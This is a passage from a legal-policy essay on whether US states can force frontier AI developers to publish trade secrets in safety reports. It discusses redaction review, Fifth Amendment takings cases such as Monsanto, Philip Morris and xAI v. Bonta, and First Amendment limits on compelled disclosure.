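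But a steward needs legal powers. METR could recommend that Anthropic disclose more about its computing power, but the company didn't have to agree. A steward also needs a standard for deciding what the public should see, and would soon face the same hard cases as an Attorney General applying Hattingh's rule. The two proposals could work together if the law set a broad public-interest standard and an independent body applied it to each document. Hattingh allows for this by suggesting that an independent administrative body could conduct the reviews.

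### Cost, expertise and delay

Reviewing AI redactions should take far fewer decisions than reviewing chemical claims. EPA received about 2,850 cases a year between June 2016 and April 2025. If a dozen AI developers each published ten documents a year with five redactions in each, the state would have 600 redactions a year to check. It could save more time by reviewing only a sample of some claims, as EPA does. It could also charge a fee, which, according to the 1992 chemicals study, would discourage weak claims and help pay for the reviews.

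Finding qualified reviewers may be harder. EMA already employs people who understand clinical trials, because it has to decide whether medicines work. An Attorney General's office has lawyers but may have nobody who can tell whether a redacted training method is new or already in use at every large developer. People with that knowledge often work for the developer or its competitors. Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle questionable claims. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can call on independent experts.

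Even a review that met its deadline could be too slow. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so if the state took 90 days to rule on a redaction, the next report might already be out. Requiring approval before publication would also give developers an excuse to publish late. It would be better for developers to publish the redacted document on time and restore any passage whose redaction the state later rejected. The state could first review redactions of test results and safeguards, because people using the model need that information most urgently.

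Secrecy claims should also expire much sooner than the ten years TSCA allows. Under a one-year limit, a developer could renew its claim for a training method that competitors still wanted, and a test score would become public automatically if the developer did not renew the claim.

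## How far the US Constitution limits forced publication

An American state that rejects a developer's secrecy claim and orders publication may have to pay for the secret. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the US Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. California, New York and Illinois largely avoid the problem in their frontier AI laws by letting developers redact trade secrets. A law without that exemption, or one with Hattingh's public-interest limit, would probably be challenged in court. Its chances of surviving would depend mainly on how much of the secret it made public and what the state had led the developer to expect.

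### The argument that publication is a taking

The takings argument against forced publication has three premises: a trade secret is property, publication destroys it, and destroying property without compensation is a taking. Critics dispute all three.

The idea that a trade secret is constitutional property comes from *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about pesticide data. Musser notes that the decision divided scholars and that courts have given patents less protection. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that patent owners can't bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. In 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises" that officials may cancel in some circumstances. It would be odd if a secret that any rival may lawfully rediscover had stronger protection than a patent. But the Supreme Court still cites *Monsanto*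 with approval, so developers can rely on it.

Whether publication destroys a secret depends on how much it reveals. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, imagines a developer with a new rule of thumb for filtering training data. The developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Hattingh argues that a company can't show an outright taking just because a disclosure contains clues to a secret.

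Publication may not be a taking even if it completely destroys a trade secret. Under the "total wipeout rule", a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of property is automatically a taking. A company can argue that publication does this to a trade secret, but some judges would apply the rule only to land. The company can also still use the information. For example, a developer could keep running a virus test after it became public. xAI replies that such information is valuable because rivals don't have it. Hattingh points out that publication also fits awkwardly with traditional takings, in which the government acquires something, such as land for a road, because a published secret ceases to exist.

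If the automatic rule doesn't apply, a court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City*, a 1978 case about building above Grand Central Terminal. The factors are how much value the owner lost, whether the law upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser says the meaning of "character" is often mysterious.

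If a state ordered the developer to publish its virus test's method, a court could see the loss as total by considering the method alone, or as small by comparing it with the value of the whole model. The developer's expectations would depend partly on the law in force when the developer created the test. The character of the action would probably favour the state, because its aim would be to prevent mass deaths rather than to acquire the test for itself.

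### Why a promise of secrecy decided *Monsanto*

Monsanto had to give EPA health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. EPA could then consider the data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, and could disclose some of it to the public. Whether this was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

Before October 1972, the pesticide law didn't specify what EPA could do with the data companies submitted. Another law made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the Supreme Court didn't consider this a guarantee of secrecy. Monsanto therefore had no reasonable expectation that EPA would keep data submitted in that period to itself, and no takings claim over it. Justice O'Connor objected in a separate opinion that the majority had not properly established whether companies knew the government used one applicant's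 data to assess another's product.

From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark their data as trade secrets, and the government promised by law to protect what they marked. If EPA broke that promise, it could be taking Monsanto's property. For data Monsanto submitted after that, the Supreme Court again found no taking, because Congress had amended the law to tell companies how EPA could use and disclose their data. The outcome depended on what the government had promised, since the data could be equally valuable to competitors in all three periods.

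Even breaking the promise would not necessarily have violated the Constitution. The law provided for arbitration over what a competitor should pay when EPA relied on Monsanto's data. If the arbitrator awarded just compensation, Monsanto would have had no claim left against the government.

### *Philip Morris* and its divided majority

According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, did so in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The Massachusetts statute required tobacco companies to submit their ingredient lists, which officials could publish if they concluded that publication could reduce risks to public health.

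The two judges in the majority agreed that the law was unconstitutional, but for different reasons. One applied the total wipeout rule. The other thought that rule applied only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The case is therefore a valuable precedent for companies, but it doesn't settle which test a court should use.

The ruling also weakens two defences that an AI law might rely on. The first is that the law serves a public purpose. Massachusetts had a public-health purpose and still lost. The second is that the published information doesn't reveal the whole secret. xAI's motion quotes the ruling's concern about a "potentially tremendous" economic impact from disclosures that make trade secrets much easier to reverse engineer. On that view, a company might still have a claim under *Penn Central* after a partial disclosure.

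### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 required it to publish a summary of its training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day xAI published a limited summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it feared the state would demand more.

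xAI argued that AB 2013 was an automatic taking and also failed the *Penn Central* test. It had started investing in its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and expected its secrets to stay legally protected. The company also complained that AB 2013 gave it no way to mark information as confidential. It argued that consumers care how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from details about its data.

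Hattingh answers that California already requires disclosures about products such as cookware, pesticides and cleaning products. AI regulation was so new when xAI made its investments that the company could not reasonably assume none would follow. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. Hattingh concedes that this is less convincing for models released since 2022 but before the law took effect, because companies can't go back and keep those models out of California.

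The public also has a stronger interest in the data than xAI concedes. CAIDP, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that outsiders need such disclosures to tell whether a developer has removed hazardous material. However, the summaries published so far are too vague to show this.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had the right to sue because California would not rule out taking action against it, but the judge found its takings claim too abstract, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). According to PPC Land, xAI had to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general industry knowledge, but it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets.

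The judge therefore didn't decide whether publishing a real dataset secret would be a taking. xAI could try again with more detail, perhaps under a protective order like those it says courts have used for AI training data in other cases. But more detail could also weaken its claim, because AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", which is less likely to reveal a more specific secret.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit in case 26-1591. Its May brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California responded in July. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI made its case to the court on 18 November and that the judges had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force. Because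 the appeal concerns only the refusal to suspend the law, the judges could uphold that refusal without saying much about when disclosure becomes a taking.

### *PhRMA v. O'Day*

A case about drug prices may matter more for Hattingh's proposal. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug companies to explain large price increases, and a state agency publishes the explanations online. The agency withholds trade secrets unless it decides the public interest requires disclosure. Hattingh's limit would similarly make some trade secrets public when people need the information, but only for catastrophic risks.

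PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, challenged the law before Oregon had published any trade secrets under it. A district judge ruled that the state would take property every time it used the public-interest exception. The Ninth Circuit, which also covers Oregon, reversed that decision in August 2025. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about PhRMA's free-speech claim, but the court rejected the takings claim. It accepted that publication would destroy a trade secret's value, but held that companies selling drugs in a "highly regulated" industry had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and could stop selling in Oregon if they valued their secrets more than those sales.

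PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asks the Supreme Court to overturn this ruling. It relies on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government required raisin growers to reserve part of their crop for the government. The Court rejected the argument that growers had accepted this requirement by choosing to sell raisins. It distinguished ordinary commerce from the benefit Monsanto had received, which was a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. PhRMA also points out that Oregon's law covers a manufacturer even if an independent wholesaler brings its drug into the state. To avoid the law, the manufacturer might have to stop supplying wholesalers nationwide.

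The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Philip Morris*. Massachusetts had also argued that it could make disclosure a condition of selling a heavily regulated product, but the First Circuit refused to let the state make companies give up constitutional rights in exchange for permission to sell tobacco.

The Supreme Court has shown some interest in the dispute. According to the docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), Oregon initially chose not to respond to the petition. xAI filed a brief on 26 March, and four days later the Court asked Oregon for a response. On 22 June it asked for the federal government's view. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, estimates that only about a dozen petitions a year receive such a request. Morgan works for a legal group that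 sides with PhRMA and hopes the Court will take the case. By early December there was no public report that the government had replied or that the Court had decided whether to hear the case.

If the Supreme Court refuses to hear the case, the Ninth Circuit's ruling will still bind federal courts in California, though not those in New York or Illinois. Even in California, a developer could argue that AI is much less regulated than medicine and that nobody needs a state licence to release a model. If the Supreme Court adopts PhRMA's view, California will find it harder to argue that companies give up their secrets by choosing to do business there.

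### Showing a secret to a regulator

Publishing a secret threatens its value far more than submitting it confidentially, because a regulator with a duty of confidence can study the virus test's method without exposing it to competitors. Hattingh suggests that, for training data too, disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need for information.

A company could still object that it had lost its right to keep the government out. xAI bases its claim of an automatic taking on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that California had to compensate farms for making them admit union organisers. Forced access to confidential files looks somewhat similar, but the Court also said that government health and safety inspections generally aren't takings. A law that lets state officials read unredacted frameworks should therefore be much easier to defend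 than one that orders companies to publish them.

Keeping data confidential doesn't remove every legal risk. Monsanto objected both to EPA publishing its data and to EPA using the data to help approve competitors' products. An AI developer might have a similar claim if an official used its secret method to help a rival pass a safety review.

| What the state does with the virus test's method | Does the secret survive? | Risk of a successful takings claim |
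|---|---|---|
| Publishes only the topics tested | Usually | Very low |
| Reads the full method in confidence | Yes | Low |
| Publishes the method after warning developers that it might | No | Uncertain |
| Publishes the method after promising secrecy | No | High, unless the state pays |

### Do today's exemptions make later laws harder to defend?

Hattingh warns that legislatures have a limited opportunity to shape companies' expectations. Once developers have relied on secrecy for years, a court is more likely to find that a new disclosure duty upsets a reasonable expectation. If California stopped letting developers redact trade secrets in 2030, a developer could argue that it had paid for a new safety test because the law let it keep the method secret.

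This is a serious concern, but permission to redact a document is weaker than the promise in *Monsanto*. SB 53 lets a developer leave a secret out of what it publishes, but does not promise that California will never demand it. Developers also have notice that the rules may change, because California must consider each year whether to update its definition of a frontier model, and New York's DIGIT can consider additional publication requirements.

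Developers have something closer to a promise of confidentiality for their summaries of internal risk, because they submit them under laws that exempt them from public-records requests. If California repealed that exemption and published trade secrets from summaries submitted before the repeal, it would be in a position similar to EPA's with the data from 1972 to 1978.

A legislature can still change what companies may expect to keep confidential in the future, as Congress did for pesticide data in 1978. Excluding older information would lose less useful information in AI than in most industries, because developers replace their models and tests so quickly. Within a year or two, a law that applied only to models released after it took effect might cover most of the safety information people needed. Today's exemptions are therefore a much bigger obstacle to publishing old secrets than to requiring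 disclosure about new models.

### Musser's advice for drafting a law

Musser stresses that the law is uncertain but offers four suggestions for reducing the risk of a successful takings claim. The first is to stop treating transparency as the answer to every AI problem. A state can sometimes set a performance standard instead, which a company can meet without revealing how it did so. For frontier models, however, someone must still check whether the company has met the standard.

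Legislators should also avoid promising permanent secrecy when companies submit information in exchange for a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model. Under *Monsanto*, the state could then publish the information later if the public needed it. Some scholars think this would defeat a takings claim, but others argue that a state can't make a company surrender its property rights to get a licence. A law could reduce the uncertainty by promising secrecy only for a fixed period and stating what would happen afterwards.

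Musser considers a way to claim compensation perhaps the most important protection. The Massachusetts tobacco law had none, and the court struck down the whole statute. The pesticide law required companies to go to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court approved. An AI law could let an arbitrator decide what a published test method was worth, so a dispute over one secret would be less likely to invalidate every disclosure duty. The state would have to budget for these payments, which might be modest for a safety test but very large for a valuable training method.

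Finally, states should prepare to defend their laws in court. The government sometimes doesn't have to pay for property it takes in an emergency, and states have more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. Musser thinks these principles could arguably cover disclosures about frontier safety testing. *Philip Morris* shows that a health purpose isn't always enough, but a specific danger from a particular model would give a state a stronger case than a general wish for transparency.

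### The First Amendment

A law that survives a takings claim could still violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts consider xAI's First Amendment claim the greater threat to SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The trade-secret exemptions in these laws do little to protect them from that claim, because a developer must still write and publish a safety framework even if it can redact parts of it.

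Whether courts uphold these laws depends largely on how strictly they review them. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Judge Bernal instead treated AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and requires no more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this claim. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports a more relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. PhRMA's petition raises a similar question, so the Supreme Court may also address it.

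A November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws suggests that a state's power to compel disclosure may depend on the kind of information. The Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treated AI laws similarly, a state might find it easier to make companies publish test scores, which they can measure directly, than explanations of how their models could contribute to a catastrophe.
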